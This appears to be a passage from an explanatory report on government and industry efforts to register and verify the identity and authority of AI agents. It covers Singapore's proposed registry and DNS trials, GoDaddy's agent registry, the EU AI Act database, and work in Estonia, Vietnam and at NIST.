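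The Straits Times reports that on 4 November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's parliament, proposed a national registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. The proposal resembles the A-corp registry, although Tin modelled it on Singpass, the country's digital identity system. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government would first work with industry to find out what works, then assess whether it needs a national registry.

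Singapore's media and technology regulator is working with four companies, including Google and Cloudflare, to see whether the domain name system, which translates website names into internet addresses, could also identify agents. In October they demonstrated a way to verify agents' identities during transactions across separate platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*.

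GoDaddy, another of the four, already runs a voluntary registry that links agents to domain names and logs each registration, renewal and revocation. Birch could use it to confirm that an agent belonged to the owner of Ash's web address, but would need another source to learn whether the agent was allowed to order 100 units or 5,000.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and the systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. Blycha and colleagues describe this rule as a first step. The database records that a system exists and who provides it, but it doesn't control what the system does afterwards. Most agents probably fall outside the rule.

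Other governments are extending digital identity to software. Blycha and colleagues report that Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents. A draft law submitted to Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would give software and digital services electronic identities that the authorities could link to an owner or manager. In the United States, NIST has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents. Neither Vietnam's draft nor NIST's work yet lets a business like Birch check whether an agent is acting within the authority its principal gave it.
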